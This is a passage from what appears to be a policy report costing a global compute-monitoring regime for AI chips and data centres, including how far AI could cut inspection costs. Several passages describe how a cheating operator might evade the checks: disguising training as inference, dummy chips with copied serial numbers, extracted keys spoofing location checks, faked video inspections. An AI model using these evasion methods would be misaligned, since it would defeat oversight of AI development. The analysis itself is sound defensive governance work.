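For a regime with broad consent, the marginal rule is the right one, at least at first, because the United States and China would keep their satellites anyway. But the $0.3 billion estimate assumes that the agencies have enough spare capacity. If the search required keeping one more large satellite in orbit, and each satellite cost $1.5 billion in 1990 prices and lasted five years, the charge would rise by about $750 million a year in today's money, to roughly $1 billion. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, China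 would run its own search. If its extra costs were similar, which is only a guess, the two countries together would spend an extra $0.6 billion to $2.1 billion a year.

The marginal rule becomes harder to defend as the regime gets older. Satellites wear out, so every few years governments have to decide whether they would replace them without the treaty. Krass reports that the United States was cutting its imaging and signals satellites by almost half after the Cold War. A permanent regime might outlive the rivalry that leads governments to pay for today's systems. More of their cost would then belong to the regime, up to the stand-alone figure if there were no other reason to keep them.

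The share rule's weakness is that it is easy to manipulate. The Congressional Budget Office observed that legislators who disliked "spy satellites" might accept the same satellites if they were called "verification satellites". Similarly, an agency that wanted a bigger budget could label more of its work as compute monitoring, which would raise the regime's apparent cost even if no extra monitoring took place.

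### Searching without consent

If one dominant power instead had to watch every other state without their cooperation, it would have no registers to compare with its images. It would also lose the help of other countries' police, who Scher and colleagues expect would find many of the chips on their own territory. Nor would it have a cheap way to settle a suspicion. According to Krass, the auditors' estimate for the quota inspections under the missile treaty works out at about $60,000 each for the inspecting side, in early-1990s prices. Without the right to visit, settling the same suspicion might take months of interception and the recruitment of an insider, and might still fail.

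Even satellites depend on consent more than the phrase "national technical means" implies. Arms treaties commonly forbid each side from interfering with the other's satellites. The missile treaty also let the United States require the Soviet Union to open missile shelters six times a year so that American satellites could see inside. Without an agreement, states could put chips underground, spread them among ordinary servers, or build decoys.

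In this situation the marginal rule and the share rule begin to produce the same estimate. Agencies can fit a small task into gaps in their work, but a very large one displaces other targets, and a government that still cares about those targets has to buy new capacity. If the search took a quarter of the effort of both the technical agencies and the CIA, it would cost about $15 billion a year at 2026 budgets, or 14 per cent of all declared American intelligence spending. A tenth would cost $6 billion and half would cost $30 billion. The fraction is an assumption, and published figures don't narrow it much, but even $6 billion is several times the combined cost of the American and Chinese intelligence efforts under a treaty.

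Two things could keep the cost toward the low end. Most countries have few AI chips and little prospect of making any, so the search would concentrate on China and perhaps a dozen others. The dominant power might also forbid its rivals to have large clusters, in which case any it found would be a violation. Krass makes the same point about the missile treaty, which was easier to monitor because it banned whole classes of missile and left no permitted number to count. If other states could keep large clusters for permitted work, the dominant power would have to know what the chips were doing, which it couldn't learn from a satellite.

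The search would also have to include friendly countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, where the key suppliers are. Allied governments and companies now help the United States get much of its information about chip smuggling. If it spied on them systematically to make sure they were not building AI of their own, it could lose some of that help and have to replace it with more spying.

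## What would the regime cost with today's methods?

No official body has published a total for a global compute monitoring regime, so any total has to be added up from its parts. With today's methods, the middle estimate is that monitoring would cost about $2.4 billion a year for scope A (large declared data centres), $4.2 billion for scope B (every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents) and $5.8 billion for scope C (scope B plus a worldwide search). Compliance would cost companies another $3 billion to $4 billion. These figures are rough, and the high total for scope C is more than fifty times the low one, mostly because nobody knows how many small clusters exist or how many buildings could hide one.

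### What official estimates cover

The closest official estimate is for a much smaller task. The Chip Security Act, a bill that a US House committee approved in March 2026, would make exporters of AI chips adopt security measures such as audits, legal attestations or location trackers. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff. At $240,000 each a year, they would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

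The same estimate puts the cost to private companies below $214 million a year, but that figure leaves out what is probably the largest expense, any location trackers a company must fit to get an export licence. Under US budget rules, a condition for getting an export licence is not a mandate, so the cost of meeting it doesn't count. The $214 million ceiling applies only to companies that need no licence but must answer the government's questions, and the Congressional Budget Office expects them to have the answers at hand.

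BIS is also short of capacity to enforce its existing rules. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) blames a relatively small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for the 2027 fiscal year, which IAPS thinks would still not close the gap. IAPS therefore favours checks that exporters or accredited private auditors could carry out, although no accreditation system exists yet. Private auditors would move much of the cost from the public budget to companies.

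### How many chips and sites there are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the most complete counts of AI chips in *AI Chip Sales*, which draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Most of its figures could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The counts include chips that owners have since retired and leave out chips from smaller manufacturers.

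The estimate uses a world stock of about 40 million H100-equivalents throughout, the projected total for the end of September 2026. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million. By June, Epoch AI had raised its figure for sales through the end of 2025 to 20.2 million, in *Largest AI Data Center*. It expects the total to double roughly every nine months, according to a New York Times article quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*. One doubling from the end of 2025 gives the September figure.

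Electricity gives a rough check on the worldwide total. By November 2026, Epoch AI had identified 99 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for computing equipment. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 megawatts, or about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At the same ratio, the 99 sites would hold about 19 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in September, when the database had 86 sites, they held an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. If 19 million is 44 per cent, the worldwide total is about 42 million. The two methods share some data, so their agreement only modestly supports the estimate.

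A register would list physical chips rather than H100-equivalents. One Google TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. There are probably fewer than 40 million AI chips in the world, so the estimate may slightly overstate the work of counting them.

The number of large sites is less certain than the number of chips. The five biggest hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, an eighth of the total. Epoch's database was missing 56 per cent of compute in September, or about 22 million H100-equivalents. If the missing sites average 55,000 each, there would be about 400 of them, and roughly 500 sites worldwide above the scope A threshold of 10,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an older estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100-equivalents need. That count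 included data centres of every kind, and many more have opened since. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports construction at 831 sites, not all of them for AI.

The middle estimate assumes 500 large sites, the low estimate 200, and the high estimate 1,000. The number can't exceed 4,000, because 4,000 sites with 10,000 chips each would hold every AI chip in the world.

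### Checking the register by sampling

Inspectors don't need to look at every chip to find out whether a register is honest. Suppose operators have declared N chips, but have secretly removed D of them and left dummies or empty slots behind. If inspectors pick n chips at random, any one missing chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. The chance that all D escape is about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to b, the risk of failure that the regime will accept, gives a formula that nuclear inspectors also use:

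n = N(1 − b^(1/D))

With a million declared chips and a 5 per cent risk of missing the removal, inspectors would have to check about 300 chips to detect the removal of 10,000, and about 3,000 to detect the removal of 1,000. At this level of risk, the number of chips to check, n, is close to 3N/D, where N is the number declared and D is the number removed, as long as D is not very small. The number of checks therefore depends on the share of chips that is missing.

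The table applies the formula to the world's 40 million chips. It assumes four rounds of checks a year, because under the draft treaty states update their registers at least every 90 days. It also assumes that each check costs $25 per chip. An inspector who costs $240,000 a year and works 220 days costs about $1,100 a day, so two inspectors who verify 100 chips a day cost about $22 a chip. The remaining $3 is for equipment.

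| Missing chips to detect | Checks per million chips | Checks for 40 million chips | Annual cost, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 12,000 | $1 million |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 120,000 | $12 million |
| 100 | 29,500 | 1.2 million | $118 million |
| 16 | 171,000 | 6.8 million | $683 million |

The middle estimate uses the $118 million row because a hundred chips is the threshold quantity for a four-month run. That amount is cheap compared with the other parts of the regime. Even checking for the loss of 16 chips, the largest cluster left unmonitored under the draft treaty, costs less than the resident inspectors described below.

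The formula assumes that an inspector always recognises a dummy. Scher and Thiergart point out that a determined cheat could copy ordinary serial numbers onto worthless hardware. A proper check might be to run the chip and have it answer a coded challenge using a secret key stored inside it. If inspectors recognised only half of the dummies, they would have to check about twice as many chips.

A more basic limit of sampling is that inspectors can pick only chips on the register. If a smuggler has 100,000 undeclared chips, no sample, however large, will include any of them.

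### Keeping inspectors on site

Checking what chips do takes much more labour, because today's methods require stationing people at the site. Filling one post day and night takes about five people. Two posts at one data centre would therefore take about ten, the same number as the Chip Security Act's extra staff. At the Congressional Budget Office's figure of $240,000 a person per year, ten people would cost $2.4 million a year for one site, or $1.2 billion for 500 sites.

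Two posts are a reasonable middle assumption because Scher and colleagues want both American and Chinese inspectors on site to approve certain runs. The regime would need 5,000 resident inspectors, about 18 times as many as the IAEA employs. They would have to understand AI hardware well enough to notice tampering, and many could earn more working for the companies they inspected. The $240,000 covers pay and benefits for American officials, but not housing near remote data centres.

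The number of posts is also a guess. Epoch treats buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as a single data centre if they share an owner or operator, so one "site" may have several halls that need watching. The high case allows four posts. Two inspectors who worked ordinary hours and relied on cameras at night would cost $480,000 a site. At 500 sites that would save almost $1 billion a year, but nobody would be there to respond if a camera failed overnight.

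The two-post arrangement costs less per chip at larger sites. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, two and a half times the size of Colossus 2 today. If two posts were still enough there, resident inspectors would cost about 65 cents a year per H100-equivalent, compared with $240 at a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents.

### Devices that record or limit what chips do

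An inspector in a data centre mostly sees rows of identical servers, so the regime would also need instruments. Scher and Thiergart comment on the cost of three methods but give no dollar figures.

| Method | How it works | What Scher and Thiergart expect it to cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inference classifiers | A small AI model screens what users ask a larger model and what it answers | Probably less than 10 per cent of the cost of running the larger model |
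| Bandwidth limits | Slow connections keep groups of chips from training a model together | Little for hardware, but inspectors and perhaps expensive physical security |
| Activity signatures | Sensors compare power use and data traffic with recordings of approved work | Somewhat expensive equipment, and a high cost in exposed secrets while inspectors read the code |

Bandwidth limits look like the best value. During training, groups of chips must constantly exchange corrections to the model, while chips that answer text questions send and receive only the text. Scher and Thiergart calculated that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, for example, needs about 1.5 million times as much data transfer between groups as answering questions with it. Methods for training over slow connections might cut the training requirement 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes a second. Scher and Thiergart therefore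 suggest a limit of 0.125 megabytes a second between groups of, say, 128 chips, which is about 100 times lower than even that reduced requirement.

At that speed, an operator would need 75 days just to load the model onto the chips. The equipment would have to open the connection briefly every day or two while inspectors watched. The limit might also rule out generating images and video, and Scher and Thiergart accept that this would be costly.

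Activity signatures have a different weakness, which is that a cheat might disguise them. Inspectors would record the pattern of a known job while they had access to its code, and would later need only the sensors to recognise it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but in tests where nobody was trying to fool them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a cheat might slow a training run until its chips looked only as busy as chips doing inference. In their example, the run would take twice as long, which a government might be willing to accept.

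Baker and colleagues point out that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of these devices, so their price is a guess. The middle estimate is $5 million a site for cameras, seals, power meters and bandwidth limiters, all replaced every five years, or $1 million a site each year. If the 500 large sites hold 90 per cent of all AI compute, the average site has 72,000 H100-equivalents, or about 560 groups of 128, and the $5 million works out to about $9,000 a group. The low estimate is $1 million a site and the high estimate is $20 million.

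On-chip meters might eventually replace some of this equipment. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each using fewer than 40,000 transistors. The extra silicon would cost little, because the blocks would add at most 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. However, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips had the feature. The cheapest option would be to adapt the counters in H100s that already record how many calculations the chips do, but these were designed for finding faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's own software. The cost estimate therefore excludes on-chip meters.

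### New chips and small clusters

Scope B adds the factories and the small sites. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 plants make the processors for cutting-edge AI chips. The regime would also have to cover plants that make the memory, package the chips and assemble the servers. The middle estimate assumes 50 plants with two posts each, which would cost $120 million a year.

The register needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think a regulator could set one up within a year. There seems to be no published figure for its running cost. For scope A, the middle estimate allows $50 million a year, which would cover about 100 staff and an equal sum for secure computers. The estimate for scope B is double that because thousands of small owners make more mistakes than a few large ones. Growth in the stock might be a bigger strain. If the stock keeps doubling every nine months,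 the register will have to take in about 60 million H100-equivalents over the next year, or more than 160,000 a day.

The cost of monitoring small clusters is the hardest to estimate because their number is uncertain. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and presumably keep most of it in large sites, but smaller cloud companies, universities, hospitals and governments also own chips. If clusters below 10,000 H100-equivalents hold 10 per cent of the stock and average 200 H100-equivalents each, there are 20,000 of them. If they hold 20 per cent and average 80, there are 100,000.

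Resident inspectors at 20,000 clusters would be too expensive, so the estimate assumes unannounced visits. A forbidden run on 100 chips takes about four months, so one visit at a random time has a one-in-three chance of falling during it. Three visits a year raise the chance of detection to 70 per cent and eight raise it to 96 per cent, provided inspectors recognise the run when they see it. A visit by two inspectors might take eight person-days with travel and paperwork, or about $9,000 in pay. The estimate uses $20,000 per visit, which also covers fares, equipment and local escorts. Three visits a year to each cluster then cost $1.2 billion, as much as the resident inspectors at all 500 large sites.

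Location checks could replace some of these visits, because many need only confirm that the chips have not moved. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres a millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds must come from within 500 kilometres of the server. IAPS considers this method relatively cheap because some chips can already identify themselves, though it provides little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another computer. It also can't detect whether the chip is doing forbidden work, so the estimate adds location checks to the register without reducing the number of visits.

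IAPS also suggests video inspections, in which an auditor directs someone at the site to walk around with a camera. These are cheaper than visits, but someone could fake them with AI-generated video.

Moving the chips in the smallest clusters to large data centres would be cheaper than visiting them where they are. Three visits a year to a cluster of 16 H100s would cost $60,000, or 12 per cent of what the chips cost in 2025. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives for universities and small companies to move their chips, which they would still own and could still use. If this halved the number of small clusters, it would save $600 million a year on visits.

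### Searching for undeclared sites

The search in scope C consists of intelligence work and the examination of suspicious buildings. For the intelligence work, the estimate uses the marginal cost to the United States and China under a treaty, which is $0.6 billion to $2.1 billion a year, with a middle value of $1.3 billion.

The second part depends on how many ordinary buildings resemble the target. Epoch's work gives some idea of the effort needed to find data centres. It locates them through company announcements, news, social media and satellite images, then studies building permits and company disclosures. Between March and September 2026, its coverage rose from 26 to 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. Most owners of the remaining compute were probably not trying to hide it. This suggests that even undisguised data centres take time to find, although Epoch had concentrated on the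 largest sites and a government could spend far more.

Power use narrows the search only for large sites. According to Scher and Thiergart, 1,000 H100s need a little over one megawatt, and the world has thousands to tens of thousands of data centres of that size. A hundred H100s use no more power than a large supermarket.

Suppose that satellite images and utility records produce a list of candidate buildings, that any hidden cluster is on it, and that officials examine some of the buildings each year at $20,000 each, the price of a visit to a small cluster. The chance of finding a particular hidden cluster is then the share of the list they examine. The three cases are:

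- The low case looks for sites of 10,000 chips. The list has 2,000 buildings and officials examine all of them, for $40 million.
- The middle case looks for sites of 1,000 chips. The list has 20,000 buildings and officials examine half, for $200 million and an even chance of success within a year.
- The high case looks for sites of 100 chips. The list has 2 million buildings and officials examine half, for $20 billion and the same even chance.

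The sizes of these lists are guesses, and the 2 million is the least reliable. A good tip could also save thousands of visits. But the cost rises a hundredfold between the middle and high cases without improving the detection probability, because far more buildings could hold 100 chips than 1,000. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory for a similar reason. They doubt that verification could rely mainly on searching for secret data centres.

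### What companies would spend

Operators would need people to escort inspectors, keep records and protect trade secrets. The estimate includes one company employee for each resident inspector, at the same pay, which comes to $1.2 billion in the middle case. It also includes $50,000 a year for each small cluster, enough to cover about a fifth of one employee's time. For the owner of 16 H100s, that adds another 10 per cent of the chips' price each year, which strengthens the case for moving them.

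The larger expense is the computing capacity that monitoring takes up. At 2025 prices, 40 million H100-equivalents would cost $1.25 trillion, or $250 billion a year over five years of use. Newer chips provide more capacity for the money, so the estimate uses $200 billion a year. Every 1 per cent of capacity used for monitoring therefore costs $2 billion a year, more than all 5,000 resident inspectors cost.

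The middle case assumes 1 per cent, enough to rerun a hundredth of all declared work to check that operators described it truthfully. The low case assumes 0.1 per cent. The high case assumes 5 per cent, which inference classifiers would use if half of all AI compute went to inference and the classifiers added the full 10 per cent to its cost. Scher and Thiergart note that developers have their own reasons to run these classifiers, such as stopping misuse, so part of this cost would exist without a treaty.

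The annual figure leaves out the cost of separating AI chips from unrelated servers. The two often share a building today, which the draft treaty discourages. Scher and colleagues admit that separating them might be more trouble than monitoring a mixed building. The cost is left out because it would fall mostly in the first years.

### The totals

The table breaks down the annual monitoring cost in millions of dollars. "Posts" are positions staffed day and night.

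| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope A** | | | |
| Resident inspectors | 96 (200 sites, two people each) | 1,200 (500 sites, two posts each) | 4,800 (1,000 sites, four posts each) |
| Devices, replaced every five years | 40 ($1 million a site) | 500 ($5 million a site) | 4,000 ($20 million a site) |
| Sampling | 12 (to detect 1,000 missing chips) | 118 (to detect 100) | 683 (to detect 16) |
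| Register | 20 | 50 | 150 |
| **Scope B adds** | | | |
| Visits to small clusters | 100 (5,000 clusters, one visit a year) | 1,200 (20,000 clusters, three visits) | 16,000 (100,000 clusters, eight visits) |
| Inspectors at chip plants | 48 (20 plants, two posts each) | 120 (50 plants, two posts each) | 480 (100 plants, four posts each) |
| Larger register | 20 | 50 | 150 |
| **Scope C adds** | | | |
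| Examining buildings | 40 | 200 | 20,000 |
| National intelligence | 600 | 1,300 | 2,100 |

The estimate for headquarters is 30 per cent of all other costs except intelligence. At the IAEA, policy, management and administration add about 28 per cent to the rest of the regular budget. Thirty per cent may be too low for a compute regime. Only about a third of the IAEA's safeguards staff are inspectors, and if the regime also needed two other employees for each resident inspector, those employees alone would cost $2.4 billion a year. But an inspector who watches one building all year should create less office work than one who moves between plants in several countries.

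The totals below, in billions of dollars a year, include headquarters.

| Scope | Monitoring: low | Monitoring: middle | Monitoring: high | Compliance: low, middle, high | Assumption that moves the monitoring total most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.4 | 13 | 0.3, 3.2, 15 | Number of large sites |
| B | 0.4 | 4.2 | 34 | 0.5, 4.2, 20 | Number of small clusters |
| C | 1.1 | 5.8 | 62 | 0.6, 4.3, 25 | Smallest site the search must find |

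The compliance figures for scope C also include $5,000 for the owner of each building that officials examine. In all three scopes, the compliance cost depends most on how much computing capacity the checks use.

The low total combines assumptions that all reduce the cost, and the high total combines assumptions that all raise it, so the true cost is unlikely to be at either end. The following estimates change one assumption at a time. Scope A would cost $2.4 billion with 500 large sites, $4.6 billion with 1,000 and $1.1 billion with 200. With 500 sites, replacing the two posts with two people working ordinary hours would cut the cost to $1.2 billion. In scope B, having 100,000 small clusters instead of 20,000 would raise the total from $4.2 billion to $10.4 billion. In scope C, searching for sites of 100 chips would raise it from $5.8 billion to about $31 billion.

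The middle estimate for scope A is $4.9 million per site, more than 20 times what the IAEA spends per site. Most of the difference comes from the cost of resident staff and devices. If a compute regime could rely on occasional visits, as the IAEA does at most sites, monitoring 500 sites at the agency's rate would cost a little over $100 million a year. That would pay for confirming that the chips were present, but not for checking how they were used.

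All these totals assume that governments cooperate. A dominant power that acted without their consent would avoid most of the cost of scopes A and B, but the lowest estimate of its intelligence spending, $6 billion a year, is slightly more than the middle estimate for a full treaty regime.

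## How far could AI cut the cost of inspection and imagery analysis?

AI would probably cut the cost of monitoring in scope C, the widest version of the regime, by about a fifth, from $5.8 billion a year to $4.6 billion. Cheaper analysis does little to reduce the cost of travel, equipment, satellites and on-site inspectors, which make up much of the budget. The estimate depends on assumptions about which tasks AI could take over, because there is little experience of using AI in real inspections.

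### What has saved inspection effort so far

In 1985 a group of the largest contributors to the UN recommended that the IAEA's budget grow no faster than inflation. The agency has looked for ways to save effort ever since. One is "integrated safeguards", which are lighter checks in states that have earned its trust. Another is remote monitoring, in which cameras and sensors send their data to Vienna so that inspectors don't have to review it at the plant.

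A regression on the agency's yearly figures from 1980 to 2022 gives a rough measure of both. Regression is a statistical method that estimates how much one quantity, here the person-days of inspection in a year, changes with each of several others. The calculation also accounts for the amount of nuclear material, the number of plants, the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants, voluntary contributions, the passage of time, and the number of states that have accepted wider access under an additional protocol.

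Each extra state under integrated safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer person-days a year, while each extra stream of remote data was associated with about 2.5 more person-days. The second result is surprising because the IAEA credited remote monitoring with saving about 277 person-days in 2010, equal to roughly 2 per cent of the days its inspectors spent in the field in 2023. Inspectors may have used the saved time for other work at the same plants, or the agency may have installed most of the equipment where its workload was already growing.

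Neither number is a reliable measure of cause and effect. The method uses eight variables to explain only 43 yearly totals, and most of those variables rose together, so it has trouble separating their effects. If each of the 69 states under integrated safeguards in 2022 saved 176 person-days, the total saving would be about 12,000 person-days a year, nearly as much as all the field days in 2023. Estimates from the early years of integrated safeguards were far smaller, at about 5 per cent of all person-days and 20 per cent at reactors and some fuel plants.

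A state needs an additional protocol before it can qualify for lighter checks, and each new protocol was associated with an increase in effort about as large as the later saving, so the two effects may roughly cancel out. When the regression uses the number of inspections instead of person-days, integrated safeguards have no clear effect unless it leaves out the growth in material and plants.

Trust and legal access may still save more than equipment does. Under integrated safeguards, the IAEA can check spent fuel at a power plant once a year instead of every three months. This eliminates three in four visits, whereas a remote camera may shorten a visit. But the agency must first examine the state more closely, often for several years.

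A compute regime could do something similar with small clusters. If half of the 20,000 clusters in the middle estimate were in countries that had earned lighter checks, and inspectors visited those once a year instead of three times, the regime would save $400 million a year without any AI. But the chance of catching a four-month run at those clusters would fall from 70 per cent to about 33 per cent. The United States and China, which have most of the chips, would also be the least likely to trust each other enough to accept lighter checks.

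### Cameras and seismic sensors

AI has probably advanced furthest in reviewing surveillance footage. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a tool that cuts the number of events a person must review by 98 per cent. Euratom's inspectors are starting to use the tool on footage from nuclear plants in the European Union.

Cutting the number of events by 98 per cent reduces a reviewer's hours by less than that, because the reviewer also has to load data, check the equipment and write reports. If looking at events took 70 per cent of the reviewer's time, the tool would reduce the total by about 69 per cent. The centre, which developed the tool, also claims that the tool still finds everything that matters. This is harder to establish than the time saved, because real diversions are very rare and someone who attempted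 one would try to make the footage look ordinary.

Some of the savings from AI would go towards reviewing a growing amount of footage. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026), in *FatCat*, propose using general-purpose AI models that handle both images and text to review IAEA footage. They expect such tools to save many hours of work, but also expect the growing volume of data to keep straining the agency's resources.

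Data centres might be easier to monitor with this kind of software than nuclear plants. Objects and activities differ so much between plants that some developers train a separate model for each camera and each area it covers. An AI data centre consists mostly of identical racks, so one model could probably serve many sites. It would detect people opening servers, moving equipment or connecting new cables.

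The test-ban network has also adopted machine learning. In 2025 its member states approved NET-VISA, a program that combines signals from many stations to work out which events most probably caused them. According to the CTBTO, NET-VISA's list of events will become the starting point for the analysts who prepare the official bulletin. A better first list should leave them fewer mistakes to correct, but they will still review it. The organisation's budget is the same for 2026 as for 2025, so there is no sign of savings yet.

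The IAEA will use such savings to meet growing demand for its services. For 2026 and 2027 it identified €4.4 million in savings across the whole agency, about half a per cent of its operational budget for the two years. AI was one of several sources, along with shorter trips and cheaper software licences. The agency plans to abolish 17.5 full-time support posts, partly through automation, and create the same number of professional posts, so its total staff will stay the same.

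### Satellite images

Even if AI did all of the IAEA's imagery analysis for free, the agency's verification budget would hardly change. The 2026 budget allocates €2.9 million, or 1.7 per cent of the money for verification, to the team that analyses commercial satellite images and some technical questions about nuclear fuel. The agency hopes for another €1.7 million in voluntary contributions.

The same is true of the search for data centres. In the high case for scope C, visits to half of the 2 million candidate buildings cost $20 billion. An analyst who could study images of 50 buildings a day would cost about $22 a building, or $44 million for the whole list. Cheaper image analysis would save at most that amount, whereas a better way to choose which buildings to visit could save billions.

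If software wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of ordinary buildings and still flagged nearly all the hidden clusters, officials would have about 20,000 buildings to visit, at a cost of $400 million. Images alone probably can't support that accuracy. Ansari notes that training the BLOOM language model used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, about what 200 H100s draw, and many ordinary commercial buildings use as much. Infrared images can show that a building gives off heat, but AI can't extract information that the images don't contain.

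AI could help more by combining images with other records, as Epoch AI does when it looks for data centres. Much of this work is reading documents in many languages and matching names and addresses, which AI can do cheaply. A government could add electricity accounts, customs records and chip sales, though a careful smuggler would avoid leaving these records.

### The price of a finished task

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Token prices are a poor guide to the cost of monitoring because a monitor needs reliable results. The cost of each result includes the AI's attempt, a person's time to check it, and any rework if it is wrong.

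Suppose an analyst needs four hours to compare a data centre's declared work with its power records. At $240,000 a year and 220 working days, the analyst costs about $136 an hour, so the task costs $545. Suppose instead that an AI system attempts the task for $5, a person spends half an hour checking the result, and one attempt in five fails and has to be redone by hand. The average cost is then $5 for the AI, $68 for the check and $109 for redoing failed attempts, which totals $182, about a third of the original cost.

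If token prices then fell by 90 per cent, the cost would drop only to about $178. Raising the success rate from 80 to 95 per cent would cut it more, to $100. Reducing the cost to a tenth of the original would require both the higher success rate and a ten-minute check. The calculation also assumes that the person notices every failure, which becomes less likely as checks get shorter.

Long tasks are harder to do reliably. Researchers often describe an AI system by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. If a system had a horizon of 16 hours, and the risk of a mistake that makes the task fail were the same in every hour of work, it would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about five hours and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes. Such a system could handle routine changes to a chip register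 with little supervision, but an investigation that takes a person a week would still need close human review.

### An upper bound on the savings

If AI can do a share *a* of the work and makes that share *s* times cheaper, the fraction of the original cost that remains is:

(1 − a) + a/s

If *a* is 0.6 and *s* is 10, 46 per cent of the cost remains. Even if the AI's work were free, 40 per cent would remain. Engineers use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

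Judging by the IAEA's budget, *a* may be lower than people expect. The agency's verification budget for 2026 is €171.4 million, of which €68.6 million goes to the three divisions that carry out inspections. Another €25 million goes to instruments, €18.2 million to computing, €14.4 million to information analysis and €12.6 million to laboratories. The remaining €32.6 million pays for management, planning and special tasks. Suppose AI could do 80 per cent of the information analysis, 40 per cent of the work in inspections, computing and management, 20 per cent in the laboratories and 10 per cent on instruments. The 40 per cent for inspections allows for the time inspectors spend at their desks. Then *a* would be about 0.38, and with *s* at 10 the budget would fall by about a third.

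The table shows the same calculation for the middle estimate of scope C. The values of *a* are guesses, and the third column gives the reason for each.

| Part of the regime | Cost now, $ million | Why AI could do this share | a | Cost with s = 10, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors at large sites | 1,200 | AI watches cameras, so one inspector is enough outside working hours | 0.4 | 768 |
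| Devices | 500 | The regime must still buy and maintain the equipment | 0 | 500 |
| Sampling of chips | 118 | Someone must still go to the rack | 0.2 | 97 |
| Register | 100 | Mostly data entry and matching | 0.7 | 37 |
| Visits to small clusters | 1,200 | Reports and planning only | 0.1 | 1,092 |
| Inspectors at chip plants | 120 | As at large sites | 0.4 | 77 |
| Examining buildings | 200 | Reports and planning only | 0.1 | 182 |
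| National intelligence | 1,300 | Analysts are less than a quarter of the extra cost | 0.2 | 1,066 |
| Headquarters | 1,031 | Mostly office work | 0.6 | 474 |
| **Total** | **5,769** | | **0.28** | **4,293** |

The total falls by 26 per cent, to $4.3 billion. It would be $4.7 billion if AI cut the cost of its share of the work by only two-thirds, as in the example of the four-hour task, and $4.1 billion if AI's work were free. The total therefore depends much less on the price of AI labour than on how many tasks governments would let AI do.

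The figure for resident inspectors has a larger effect than any other row except headquarters. Staffing two posts day and night takes 336 hours a week. If the American and Chinese inspectors both worked ordinary hours and one person covered nights and weekends, the site would need 208 hours, or 38 per cent fewer. AI would have to be good enough at watching the cameras for each government to accept that its own inspector was sometimes absent.

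Governments might allow more automation than this. If AI watched the sites alone outside working hours, *a* for resident inspectors could reach 0.8. Robots or remotely guided cameras might do half the work of visits and sampling. Developers are already working on robotic assistants that would take over dull or hazardous tasks during nuclear inspections. If 90 per cent of the register work and 80 per cent of headquarters work were also automated, about half the cost would be open to automation and the total would fall to $3.1 billion.

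Companies would also save about $430 million a year in the middle case, because fewer resident inspectors would need fewer company escorts. The largest compliance cost, the computing capacity that checks use, would not fall. It might rise if AI inspectors reran more work because their labour was cheap.

### False alarms

Automated detection can also create work. The classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy relied on measurements such as power use, network traffic and how busy the chips were, and nobody was trying to fool them. According to Ansari, their accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several cloud providers. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detection based on power use, so any example has to assume one.

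Suppose the regime puts sensors on all 20,000 small clusters and checks each cluster with a classifier once a month. At any time, 20 clusters are running forbidden training. The classifier detects 95 per cent of training and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other work. In the first case below, nobody else is training models. In the second, 6,000 clusters are doing small training runs that the rules allow. The classifier flags most of these as well, because it can detect training but not whether a run is above the limit.

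| | No permitted training | 6,000 clusters with permitted training |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden runs flagged each month | 19 | 19 |
| Other clusters flagged each month | 999 | 6,399 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Annual cost of visiting every flagged cluster | $244 million | $1.5 billion |

In the first case, using the classifier to visit only flagged clusters could cost less than half the $1.2 billion a year that scheduled visits to the same clusters cost, even with another $200 million for sensors ($10,000 a cluster). In the second case, it would cost more than the scheduled visits. The difference comes from how many people lawfully use their chips for training, which is unrelated to how well the AI does its task.

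A reviewer at a desk could dismiss many of the alarms before anyone made a visit. Spending an hour on each of the 77,000 alarms in the second case would cost about $10 million a year. If this removed nine alarms in ten, the remaining visits would cost $154 million. But most of the evidence for dismissing an alarm would come from the operator's own records, so a cheating operator could prepare a plausible explanation in advance.

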